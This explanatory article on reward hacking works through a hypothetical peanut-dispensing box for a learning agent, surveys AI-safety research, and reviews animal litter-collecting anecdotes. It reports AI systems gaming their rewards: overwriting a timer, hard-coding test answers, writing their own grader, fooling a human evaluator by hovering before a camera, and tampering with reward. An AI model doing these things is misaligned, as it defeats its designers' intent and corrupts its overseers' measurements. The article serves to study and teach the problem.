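# Reward hacking in simple learning agents: what goes wrong when the reward is a proxy, such as a delivered peanut

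## What is rewarded when a machine hands out a peanut?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher scores. Nobody shows it the correct action, so what it learns depends heavily on the score. In most practical tasks, the score is only a proxy for what the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a program earns a high score through behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose. This can happen even in a simple program that chooses between three actions.

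### The peanut box

Suppose a park has a litter problem, and a designer installs a box with a slot, a sensor behind the slot and a dispenser that drops peanuts. The box is meant to drop a peanut when litter goes in, but its crude sensor also accepts many twigs. This is a hypothetical teaching example that nobody has built or tested, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

On each trial, the agent deposits litter, deposits a twig, or waits. A peanut is worth 1. Depositing litter takes an effort of 0.4, because the agent has to find and carry it, and brings a peanut 90% of the time. Depositing a twig takes an effort of 0.1 and brings a peanut 80% of the time. Waiting takes no effort and never brings a peanut.

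| Action | Effort | Chance of a peanut | Expected proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit litter | 0.4 | 90% | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Deposit a twig | 0.1 | 80% | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The agent trains on the *proxy reward*, which here is the value of any peanut it receives minus the effort it spends. The *true reward* measures what the designer wants, and the agent never receives it. Depositing a twig earns a higher proxy reward than depositing litter, but its true reward is the same as that of doing nothing.

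A designer who checks only the payout rates could easily miss this, because the machine pays more often for litter than for twigs. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong objects for which it pays, is very high at 80%, but even a rate of 65% would leave twigs slightly ahead (0.55 against 0.5). Twigs come out ahead because they take less effort, which the designer didn't set.

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions and changes its choices in response to reward. In the peanut box, it is a small program. Its *policy* is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is a run of trials with a beginning and an end. Over an episode of 100 trials, always depositing litter has an expected proxy return of 50 and a true return of 100. Always depositing twigs has an expected proxy return of 70 and a true return of 0. Choosing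 between litter and twigs with equal probability has an expected proxy return of 60 and an expected true return of 50.

More generally, if the policy picks litter with probability p and a twig with probability q, the expected proxy reward per trial is 0.5p + 0.7q and the expected true reward is p. Litter scores higher than waiting on both measures. But each percentage point of probability that shifts from litter to twigs raises the episode's proxy return by 0.2 and lowers its true return by 1.

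The standard formal setting for all this is the Markov decision process. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated test worlds, give the usual ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R(s, a) that attaches a number to each action in each state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever came before. Many authors add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy π is then

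J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The peanut box is about the smallest possible case because it has only one state. The box resets after every trial, and litter and twigs never run out. With γ = 0.9 and no final trial, the expected proxy return is 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7 for always depositing twigs and 5 for always depositing litter. Changing γ changes both returns, but the return for twigs is always higher.

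Leike and colleagues add a second function, R*, to represent what the designer wants. They call it the performance function and hide it from the agent. They note that in real cases R* is only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and even the designer has no access to it. The peanut box is artificial in this respect because its R* is a column in a table.

### From the rule to the reward

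Several steps lie between the designer's rule and the number the agent receives as reward. The designer has to translate the rule into a particular behaviour, a sensor has to detect that behaviour, a dispenser has to release a peanut in response to the sensor's reading, and the delivered peanut has to register as reward. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

A reward may reinforce the wrong behaviour. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. The height was measured correctly, but it was a poor proxy for stacking.

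In other cases, the description is fine but the sensor cannot detect whether the behaviour took place. The twig is one example. Dario Amodei and colleagues published another in 2016, a thought experiment that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells. In it, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its cameras.

Reward hacking can also occur when the sensor works correctly but the rule for giving rewards is flawed. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, as Krakovna and colleagues recount, the agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. This was reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Each hit was real, but the agent could earn rewards from the same blocks repeatedly, so the boat went in circles hitting them without finishing the race. A box that dispenses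 peanuts for litter would have the same flaw if the agent could pull its litter back out on a string and deposit it again.

The last step is from dispenser to reward. The reward signal has a physical location, and an agent in the real world might be able to reach it. Reward tampering means getting reward by changing the process that measures or delivers it. In the extreme case that Krakovna and colleagues imagine, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. In the park, the equivalent would be prising the lid off the peanut hopper.

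The borders are not sharp, since closing a camera interferes with measurement and could also be called tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, groups camera tricks and reward tampering as exploits of the environment, separate from exploits of a judge or of surface features such as an answer's length. A comment on Alex Turner's essay *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* discusses an AI system that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it read zero. The commenter treats the timer as an input, like a camera, but admits that edge cases probably exist, and proposes drawing the causal chain and asking where the agent intervenes on it. That seems more useful than arguing over the label, because the answer shows the designer which part to fix.

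### What counts as reward hacking

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking, taken as a synonym, means getting high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended rule. Depositing twigs fits both definitions because the machine delivers peanuts while the litter stays on the grass.

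Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. Someone testing only the algorithm would count the twig policy as a success, since the algorithm found the action that brings the most reward. They also count the training environment as part of the specification. In a bare concrete yard with no twigs in reach, the peanut box would have the same bad sensor but no twig loophole.

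Terminology varies. Leike and colleagues write "reward gaming". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use "gaming" in the title of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* but "hacking" in the abstract, where they say they give the first formal definition of the phenomenon. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates reward hacking with specification gaming and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

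Those differences are mostly harmless, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, points out one that matters: people use the term both for exploiting a flawed training reward and for a language model cheating on a task in its instructions, for instance at chess. That kind of cheating may or may not result from a flawed training reward. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, acknowledges in a footnote that the models it catches cheating receive no reward for their scores on its tests. Turner objects that the 2016 definition combined a different pair of behaviours: finding an unintended solution to the task, and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. The peanut box involves a flawed training reward and an unintended solution, but an agent can settle on twigs without representing reward at all.

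Formal definitions also differ on whether the box's failure counts as reward hacking. According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a change of policy induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the training reward and lowers the expected return under the intended reward. A switch from litter to twigs meets this definition, but a switch from waiting to twigs does not, because the return under the intended reward is 0 before and after. In both cases, the designer pays for peanuts and gets no litter collected. The broader wording about failing the intended rule works better for judging an agent's final behavior, since it does not depend on where the agent began.

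*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the term "reward hacking" to single actions whose proxy reward far exceeds their true reward. Depositing twigs, with a gap of 0.7, is the obvious candidate. The paper measures the misalignment of a whole policy by the average absolute gap between the two rewards. Always depositing twigs scores 0.7, and always depositing litter scores 0.5 because the proxy undervalues litter by that much. Always waiting scores 0, so the measure, taken alone, ranks an idle agent as the best aligned of the three. This is a reason to be careful about subtracting two rewards that nobody has put on a common scale.

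### Why designers settle for a proxy

A designer can sometimes fix this by rewarding the rule itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of picking out the image tiles that contain a traffic light, a target that is fairly easy to describe precisely. In its brief on specification, CSET explains that for many other tasks, the nuances of what people intend are hard to express mathematically. Leike and colleagues go further and call an error-free reward function nearly impossible for any reasonably complex real-world task.

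In the Lego stacking task, Krakovna and colleagues explain, ruling out the flipped block would also mean requiring that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions. Litter is also harder to define than it sounds, because the designer has to decide whether half a sandwich counts, or a twig with chewing gum on it. By contrast, the designer can buy a sensor for size and weight.

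A person could judge each deposit instead. People often recognise a good outcome more easily than they can define one, which is the idea behind learning a reward function from human feedback. However, the learned function is still a proxy, and the people can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was meant to grasp an object but hovered between it and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. Someone would also have to sit beside the box in the park all day, which the designer bought the machine to avoid.

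Timing is another reason to reward a proxy. The designer ultimately wants a clean park, which comes late and depends on the weather, the visitors and the bins as well as on the agent. From a reward that arrives so long after the deposit, the agent can learn little about which deposit helped. A peanut is easier to link to a particular deposit because it drops within a second or two.

### Loopholes that pay more and loopholes that tie

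With the numbers above, the loophole yields more reward than the rule, 0.7 against 0.5, so an ideal learner with unlimited trials ends up depositing twigs. A better learning algorithm makes that outcome more certain. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so a correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

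If the box had a somewhat better sensor, with a false acceptance rate of 60%, a twig would bring 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the same as litter. Every mixture of litter and twigs would then have the same expected proxy return, 50 over 100 trials, while the true return could be anything from 0 to 100. Maximising reward would no longer determine what the agent does. Chance events, such as which action happened to be rewarded first, could decide it, in a way that depends on the learning algorithm. A tie is also much easier to fix, because any bonus for litter, however small, makes litter the better choice, whereas the original box needs a bonus of more than 0.2. Below 60%, litter has the higher expected proxy return, so an agent that still prefers twigs is failing to maximise its own reward.

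Published test worlds include loopholes that earn as much as the intended behaviour and loopholes that earn more. In the boat race of Leike and colleagues, a small grid version of Coast Runners, the agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns the same amount as sailing round the track. In their tomato garden, the agent earns reward for every plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. One cell holds a bucket, and when the agent has it over its head, all the plants look watered. Standing there earns the maximum reward, which real watering can hardly match because plants keep drying out.

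The reward favours staying in the bucket, but reward alone cannot explain why an agent shuffles on one arrow tile, because the agent could have received just as much by following the rule. A switch from sailing to shuffling would not count as reward hacking under the definition that requires proxy return to rise, because the reward stays the same while the boat stops making progress.

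## How does a simple learner come to prefer the loophole?

A designer can read the expected rewards of the peanut box off a table, but the agent has to estimate them from the peanuts it gets. One standard method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. For each action in each situation, the agent stores a number, Q, that estimates the return from taking that action, and it revises the number each time it takes the action there.

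### Learning from one-step trials

In the peanut box, a trial ends with the deposit, so the estimate only has to track an average reward. After each trial, the agent updates the estimate for the action it took and leaves the other two alone:

Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that just arrived, and r − Q is the error in the old estimate. The *learning rate* a, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects at each update. Suppose a = 0.1 and the twig estimate is 0. A twig that brings a peanut gives r = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.09. If the next twig brings nothing, r = −0.1 and the estimate falls to 0.071. The estimate is a running average in which the newest reward has a weight of one tenth and the weight of every older reward shrinks by a tenth at each update.

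With a = 1, the latest reward would replace the estimate. Indiana University's *Reinforcement learning in SMARTS*, a teaching page about simulated creatures that learn to find plants, says this is usually a bad idea because the latest information may be faulty. In the peanut box, a single litter deposit that brought no peanut would be enough to put the agent off depositing litter.

The agent also needs a way to choose between actions. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks at random among all its actions on a fixed share of trials, called the *exploration rate*, and takes the action with the highest estimate on the rest. With three actions and an exploration rate of 10%, each action is picked at random on about 3% of trials. The action with the highest estimate is also taken on the remaining 90%, for a total of about 93%.

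### 360 trials of good behaviour

Suppose the agent first trains in a yard with no twigs until its estimate for litter settles at 0.5. The designer then moves the box to the park. The twig estimate starts at 0, and the agent picks up a twig at random about once in 30 trials.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every twig bring exactly the average reward of 0.7. Each try then closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and 0.7, so after n tries the estimate is

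0.7(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 0.480 after eleven tries and 0.502 after twelve, when it passes the estimate for litter. Twelve random twigs take about 12 × 30 = 360 trials.

| Twigs tried | Expected trial | Twig estimate | Favourite action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Litter |
| 3 | 90 | 0.19 | Litter |
| 6 | 180 | 0.33 | Litter |
| 9 | 270 | 0.43 | Litter |
| 12 | 360 | 0.50 | Twig |
| 32 | about 381 | 0.68 | Twig |

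The last row comes so soon after the one before because the agent now deposits a twig on 93% of trials. It took 360 trials to deposit the first twelve twigs but takes only about 21 to deposit the next twenty.

The agent's behaviour doesn't change before the switch. It deposits litter on 93% of trials both at the start and just before trial 360, because its choice depends only on which estimate is highest, not on how close the others are. A designer who watched the first 300 trials would have an accurate record of good behaviour but couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do at trial 400, because the twig estimate was changing and the deposits didn't show it. After the switch, the expected proxy return per 100 trials rises from 49 to 67 while the true return falls from 93 to 3, so someone who monitored only the reward would think the agent had improved.

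A different way of choosing would give the designer some warning. Indiana University describes one in which an action's probability grows with its estimate, so actions with estimates close to the highest get more tries. Suppose the probability is proportional to e raised to five times the estimate. With litter at 0.5, the agent picks twigs on 7% of trials when their estimate is 0, and on 36% when it is 0.4. The designer would see the agent picking twigs more often well before they became its most common choice.

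### What the average leaves out

Each twig brings 0.9 or −0.1, never the average of 0.7, and the order of these results affects the estimate. In about one run in six, the first eight twigs all bring peanuts, and the estimate passes 0.5 on the eighth. The random picks also come at irregular intervals, so the wait for the twelfth twig averages 360 trials with a standard deviation of about 100.

The litter estimate also keeps fluctuating around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, because the learning rate is fixed at 0.1. Two empty litter deposits in a row lower it from 0.5 to 0.33, and a twig estimate that has followed the average path is above 0.33 from the seventh try on. Once the twig estimate is higher, the agent rarely deposits litter, so the litter estimate stays low for a while as the twig estimate climbs. The first switch therefore probably tends to come somewhat before trial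 360. It may not last, because one empty twig can drop the twig estimate back below the litter estimate when the lead is narrow, but on average each further twig widens the lead.

The calculation also depends on the training in the yard. An agent that started in the park with all three estimates at 0 would have a roughly even chance of going straight to twigs, depending on which object first brought it a peanut. Runs that went straight to twigs would have no early period of good behaviour.

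### What the delay depends on

Keeping the same average rewards, here is the delay when one setting changes at a time:

| Setting changed | Random twigs needed | Expected trials before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 360 |
| Learning rate 0.5 | 2 | 60 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 125 | 3,750 |
| Exploration rate 1% | 12 | 3,600 |
| Exploration rate 0 | – | No switch |
| False acceptance rate 65% | 23 | 690 |
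| False acceptance rate 60% or lower | – | No switch |

The learning rate and the exploration rate affect how soon the agent finds out that twigs bring more reward, but they don't change the outcome as long as it explores at all. An agent that never explores may never find out. As Indiana University puts it, "Nothing is learned about an action that is not tried." If such an agent's estimates were 0.5 for litter and 0 for everything else, it would switch away from litter only after eight unrewarded deposits in a row, and the chance that any given eight deposits all go unrewarded is one in a hundred million.

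However, this protection works only if the twig estimate starts low. If it had started at 1, the agent would have deposited a twig on its first trial in the park. Assuming each reward equalled its average, the estimate would then have fallen towards 0.7 and stayed above litter's 0.5. An agent without exploration also can't discover better ways of doing what the designer wants. For example, it will wait forever if all its estimates start at 0 and it breaks ties by waiting.

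Only the false acceptance rate in the table affects which action yields more reward after accounting for effort. Twigs yield more than litter only when that rate is above 0.6. If both objects took the same effort, the threshold would be 0.9. The agent would still end up choosing twigs if a better sensor lowered the rate from 80% to 65%, although the designer would see nearly twice as many trials of good behaviour first.

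The threshold can also change after the designer has tested the machine. If litter becomes scarce and the effort of finding it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, litter is worth only 0.3, and twigs are the better choice whenever the false acceptance rate is above 0.4. The agent makes litter scarce by collecting it, so a sensor that was good enough in a dirty park may not be good enough once the park is clean.

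### When the peanut is several steps away

Most tasks take more than one action. The agent may have to walk to the litter before it can deposit it, and walking brings no peanut. Q-learning deals with this by adding a term for future value:

Q ← Q + a(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

The term max Q′ is the highest of the estimates Q′ for the actions available in the next situation. The discount factor γ makes a reward that arrives s steps from now worth γˢ times as much as the same reward now. If the action ends the trial, there is no next situation, so the extra term is zero and the rule is the running average again.

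The extra term carries value backwards from the peanut. The first rewarded deposit raises only the estimate for depositing. On the next trip, the move just before the deposit leads to a situation with a positive estimate, so the estimate for that move rises too. If litter takes five moves and then a deposit, the first move gets a positive estimate only on the sixth trip. If a twig takes one move and then a deposit, that move gets a positive estimate on the second trip, provided the first trip brought a peanut. A nearby loophole is therefore quicker to learn, regardless of its value.

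The twig may also be worth more than litter. Suppose effort doesn't matter, litter always brings a peanut, and γ = 0.9. If litter's peanut is five steps away, it is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the twig has an 80% chance of bringing a peanut one step away, it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The agent takes the twig even though litter is more reliable. In the one-step box, γ could not change which action was worth more, but here it can. With γ = 0.95, litter is worth 0.77 and the twig 0.76, so the agent prefers litter.

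That reversal holds only if the episode ends after one deposit. If the agent can go back for more, twigs bring 0.8 peanuts every two steps, while litter brings one every six steps. Making the agent more patient then no longer favours litter.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent stores them in a table, tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and shrinks its learning rates slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A fixed rate of 0.1 fails the last condition, which is why the litter estimate kept fluctuating. The correct values in the theorem are those of the reward the agent receives, so if a faulty sensor rewards twigs, the agent is guaranteed under these conditions to learn how much reward twigs bring.

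### Is it the reward or the search?

An agent can also settle on the wrong behaviour when the reward favours the right one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how similar this looks to a case where the reward favours the wrong behaviour. The lab is a browser tool for teaching Q-learning in a gridworld, a simulated grid of square cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and the goal is eight steps away in the opposite corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and each earlier step gives −0.1. Two pits lie four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the episode. The default penalty for falling into a pit is 10, but students can change it.

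With γ = 0.95, walking to the goal has a discounted return of 10 × 0.95⁷ minus about 0.60 in step penalties, or 6.38. Walking to a pit with reward R returns R × 0.95³ minus about 0.29. The two are equal at R = 7.774, which is the break-even point here, as a false acceptance rate of 0.6 is in the peanut box. When Jueng set the pit reward to 20, the best policy under the written reward was to head for the nearest pit, and Q-learning found it in all 10 runs.

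At a pit reward of 5, the agent also ended up in a pit in all 10 runs, although the pit was worth only about 4.0 and the goal was still worth 6.38. The pits are closer, and falling into one ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal, so the goal's higher value rarely spreads back to the start. Jueng calls this an exploration failure, after first misreading it as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models in similar small worlds can also lock into a locally rewarding strategy before they find a safer one.

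An agent may fall into pits because the reward favors it or because the agent has explored too little, and a designer can't tell which just by watching. Jueng advises computing the best policy under the reward as written and comparing the agent's behavior with it. If that policy also enters the pit, more training won't help and the reward has to change; otherwise, better exploration may be enough. The comparison is easy for 25 cells, but in larger tasks it may be impossible to compute the best policy, which makes the diagnosis much less certain.

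### Learning without estimates

Some agents adjust the probabilities of their actions directly, without storing estimates of value. A policy-gradient learner, for example, makes an action more likely when it brings more than the recent average reward and less likely when it brings less.

Suppose such an agent deposits litter on 95% of trials and twigs on 5%, and has stopped waiting altogether. Its average reward is 0.51. Litter earns 0.5, just below that average, and twigs earn 0.7, well above it, so on average the agent shifts towards twigs. The shift is slow at first because twigs are rare, and it speeds up as they become common. In a standard version of the method with a learning rate of 0.1, the average path reaches an even split after about 620 trials and 95% twigs after about 620 more. The change is gradual, but this agent too ends up depositing mostly twigs. Leike and colleagues trained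 one agent of each type in their test worlds, and both learned to exploit the faulty rewards.

Much larger learners also show the delay before a loophole takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs in which small language models were trained on programming problems with a policy-gradient method. Each run left one of two loopholes open. In some runs, the model could write the test function that judged its code. In others, it could see a few example tests and hard-code their answers. A successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution. Deng and colleagues define the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

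How often a model hacked at the start did not determine when onset came. Some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach onset, and some that hacked very little reached it quickly. Chance also played a large part. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset of five other runs with identical settings, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. Seeing no hacking early in one run is therefore weak evidence even about a repeat of that run.

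Sampling more answers per problem could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that a rare hack then has more chances to turn up, and training reinforces it when it does. The same explanation would apply to a higher exploration rate in the peanut box. Hacking also started earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, where correct answers are rare and compete only weakly with hacks. This resembles the park running short of litter, since the hack earns no more reward than before but the honest alternative is rewarded less often.

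### Why no intent is needed

The Q-learning agent in the park stores three numbers. Its update rule contains a reward, an old estimate and a learning rate, and nothing in it refers to the designer, the rule about litter or the sensor's errors. Swapping the names "litter" and "twig" throughout the program would not change the arithmetic. The agent deposits twigs because 0.502 is greater than 0.5, with no plan to cheat and no need to understand the machine.

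The reward doesn't mark the twig as a loophole either. Leike and colleagues make this point about their tomato garden, where the agent earns full reward by putting a bucket over its head. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters all the plants. Both could bring the same reward, and only the designer's wishes make the bucket a loophole.

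The process that finds loopholes also finds solutions that people admire. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine learning systems that surprised their builders. One concerns AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol broke the conventions of expert play and helped it win. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, describes its training as constantly trying new strategies and adopting those that work, with millions of small discoveries building on one another. In Go, winning is exactly what the designer wants, so an unconventional way of winning is welcome. An agent that tries a twig, gets rewarded and keeps using twigs is learning in the same way, but its reward is a poorer match for what the designer wants.

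A more capable agent might still act with intent, representing the designer's rule accurately and depositing twigs anyway. Its deposits could look the same as those of the agent with three numbers, so showing intent would require other evidence.

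## Have animals paid in food cheated the machine?

People have built machines much like the peanut box for real birds. Stories about these machines often include cheating, but there is little evidence for it. In the closest real match to the twig, rooks brought wood instead of litter, but they seem to have earned nothing by it. A story about a dolphin that tore up litter to earn more fish fits the definition of reward hacking better, but it is only an anecdote.

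### The crow vending machine

The best-known machine is one Josh Klein designed for a master's thesis at New York University. *The Crow Vending Machine*, his project page, described a device that would teach crows to exchange found coins for peanuts. Klein put the value of coins lost in the United States at more than $215 million a year.

The training went in stages. The crows first got coins and peanuts together in a dish, and then Klein took the peanuts away. As the crows rummaged for the missing food, they would knock coins into a slot by accident, and the machine would release more peanuts. In the last stage, they were supposed to find coins themselves.

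In December 2008, The New York Times reported that these stages had already happened. According to its item, quoted in Make's *Year in Ideas 2008 from the NYTimes* (2008), Klein took the machine to the Binghamton Zoo in June, where the crows quickly learned that coins produced peanuts and the most resourceful began looking for more coins.

In April 2009, the newspaper withdrew the zoo story in an editors' note, which HuffPost reprinted. Klein had never been at the zoo, which had no crows on display that June, and the fact-checker had not called to ask. He had worked with captive crows in a Brooklyn apartment. A Binghamton professor had helped him try the machine twice in Ithaca, without success, and experts on corvids (the crow family) thought it unlikely to work as intended. The editors did confirm that the machine existed.

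Klein (2009) replied three days later in *Correction* that an intern had confused Binghamton with Brooklyn, where he had "proven the entire training process with captive crows", and that the intern had reported his plan for a zoo test as something that had already happened. He added that the newspaper's system had lost his own request for a retraction, and that the experts had been enthusiastic when he dealt with them. According to the newspaper, Klein had implied that the Brooklyn work was preliminary to work at the zoo.

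Whoever caused the mistake, both sides agree that no zoo crow used the machine. Klein says the outdoor test was meant to check whether wild crows would approach the box. *Something to Crow About*, an article on Oprah Winfrey's website, mentions a non-working model that he left at a dump in Ithaca, which could not have taught crows anything about coins. The article also says that Klein taught a privately owned crow called Pepper to trade coins for peanuts.

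The evidence that any crow learned to trade coins for peanuts is therefore mostly Klein's own claim about captive birds. He presented the machine at the TED conference in 2008, and TED's website now lists the talk as *A thought experiment on the intelligence of crows*. Klein's team later released plans for a build-it-yourself version, the Crow Box. Corvid Research's *Butts for nuts*, a blog post by a crow scientist, reports that nobody has succeeded with the final stage of the Crow Box's training. None of these accounts describes a crow getting a peanut for anything other than a coin.

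### What the rooks tried

In August 2018, Puy du Fou, a historical theme park in western France, put six captive rooks to work picking up cigarette ends and scraps of paper. The idea came from a bird show in which a crow was supposed to bring a princess a rose. At one performance, according to Popular Science's *We trained crows to pick up garbage, but can we teach ourselves?*, the crow brought a piece of trash instead.

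Christophe Gaborit, the park's head of falconry, trained the rooks with a two-door cabinet. Smithsonian magazine's *A French Theme Park Taught Crows To Pick Up Trash* explains that when a rook put litter in a slot, Gaborit pulled a board to reveal a snack.

AFP (2018), in *Rubbish-collecting crows a star attraction at French theme park*, reported some "instances of cheating", in which rooks tried to steal rubbish from one another and claim the food. Theft changes which bird eats, but the litter still ends up in the box and earns one nugget. If the rule is that litter should leave the ground, the stolen litter still satisfies it. The park would lose out only if the thieves stopped searching for litter of their own.

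In a case closer to the twig, Gaborit also said the rooks had already tried to dupe him with wood shavings in place of rubbish, according to The National's *French theme park sends rooks out on litter patrol*. HowStuffWorks' *French Rooks Trained as Park Janitors* adds that wood chips and leaves earned no snack. That is plausible, because AFP found Gaborit holding the box and dispensing the food himself, so he was acting as the sensor and could see what the bird had brought.

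Reward hacking requires the trick to earn something. If the false acceptance rate were zero, a twig in the peanut box would earn −0.1 instead of 0.7, and an agent that deposited one would only be exploring. "Dupe" is also Gaborit's interpretation. A rook that has earned food for scraps of paper may treat a wood shaving as one more scrap. Knowing whether the rooks brought wood more often when Gaborit was distracted would help, but the press reports give only the trainer's remark and no counts.

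The park also worried that people would cheat. MPR News' *French theme park asks* (2018) reports that a falconer kept watch to stop visitors from dropping litter just to make work for the birds. The park was already clean, and its president, Nicolas de Villiers, said the purpose was to teach visitors to pick up after themselves. A visitor who dropped a wrapper to see the birds collect it would have been rewarded with a show for the behaviour the park wanted to stop.

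### Peanuts for wild birds

In *Conditioning Wild Birds* (2025), the hobbyist Stephen Chasey gives a more useful account of a working machine. He built a feeder that drops peanuts when a bird puts something in a hole, and trained wild pigeons and jackdaws on a balcony. The durations are from the jackdaws.

| Stage | Loose food | Peanuts on a timer | Objects to deposit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
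| 0 | A little, near the site | No | None | About 1 week |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Supplied | 1–2 weeks |
| 2 | No | Yes | Supplied | 2–3 weeks |
| 3 | No | No | On the platform | 3–4 weeks |
| 4 | No | No | Near the platform | Not yet known |
| 5 | No | No | Birds find their own | Not reached |

As in Klein's design, the first deposits were accidents. Birds looking for food tossed and kicked the bottle caps and cigarette butts around, and some fell in. After 10 or 20 accidents, the birds began to associate depositing those objects with food. Chasey then gradually moved a dish of caps away from the platform, and finally put objects on the floor. The pigeons reached stage 3 in less than two months but showed little promise of going further, while the jackdaws reached stage 4.

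This first-hand account describes a clear procedure, but it covers only one balcony and omits the number of birds and deposits. Chasey reports no cheating. If the machine released a peanut for anything that fell in the hole, as the description suggests, screws and scraps of plastic would have worked too. The jackdaws went first for the caps and butts they had trained with. An agent that arrives in the park with a high reward estimate for litter and rarely explores would behave in much the same way, at least for a while.

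At stage 4, the birds also earned peanuts for objects that Chasey had put out. This was a deliberate training step, but it removed no litter from the street.

The Swedish company Corvid Cleaning wanted to reach stage 5 across a whole town. In 2022, during a science week in Södertälje, near Stockholm, it pitched bins that would give wild crows food for cigarette butts. Popular Science's *No, crows aren’t cleaning up cigarette butts in Sweden* found little sign of progress after that. Ubergizmo's *Can crows be trained to clean the streets* (2025) says that the company trained a handful of crows and launched a pilot, but that no public data showed how many butts they collected. Town officials told the press that no further collaboration followed, according to IBTimes UK's *Sweden's Smart Device Trains Crows to Collect Urban Trash for Food*. The company went bankrupt in October 2025, with no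 employees and a turnover of around 7,000 kronor (about $750). Posts claiming that the crows are still at work continue to circulate.

Some people also say that these crows cheated. In *Butts for nuts*, a blog post written after the bankruptcy, Donnelly says the birds supposedly "started to try to game the system", but gives no source or observation that anyone could check. A Corvid Research post with the same title, from the company's early days, had predicted that some crows would steal food from the birds doing the work and others would take cigarettes that nobody had thrown away yet. This prediction may later have been retold as something that happened.

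Wild crows may lose interest. "You've got to give them more than peanuts," Kevin McGowan, a crow researcher at Cornell, told The New York Times in an article that Actipedia's *Crows That Pick Up Trash* reposts. In the peanut box, a peanut is always worth 1. If it is worth v instead, litter brings 0.9v − 0.4 and a twig brings 0.8v − 0.1. Litter stops being worth the effort when v falls below about 0.44, but twigs remain worthwhile down to 0.125. A nearly full agent would therefore give up on litter first and could keep depositing twigs. Litter would beat twigs only if the treat were worth more than three peanuts.

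### The dolphin that tore up litter

Kelly was a dolphin at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies in Mississippi, where trainers gave the dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from their pool. Sunny Skyz's *A Dolphin Named Kelly Was So Smart, She Trained Her Humans* (2022) says that when someone dropped paper into the water, Kelly hid it under a rock at the bottom. FunFactz's *A Dolphin Named Kelly Invented Her Own Economy and Trained Her Trainers*, a page on a trivia site, says that she tore paper into tiny pieces and traded each one separately.

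If this is accurate, it is reward hacking. The trainers wanted a clean pool but rewarded each piece, so a sheet torn into five pieces earned five fish instead of one, and the rest of the sheet stayed in the water between trades. The habit could have started when a scrap came off by accident and earned a whole fish.

The evidence for this story is weak. Sunny Skyz traces Kelly's fame to a 2003 Guardian article by Anuschka de Rohan, and there seems to be no published study of Kelly's behaviour. Without a record of the trades, nobody can tell how often she tore paper, or whether she did it more because it earned more fish. FunFactz, a trivia site, also claims that she traded in a gull and taught the trick to her calf, which taught others, but those claims need a better source.

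### Pigeons fed by a clock

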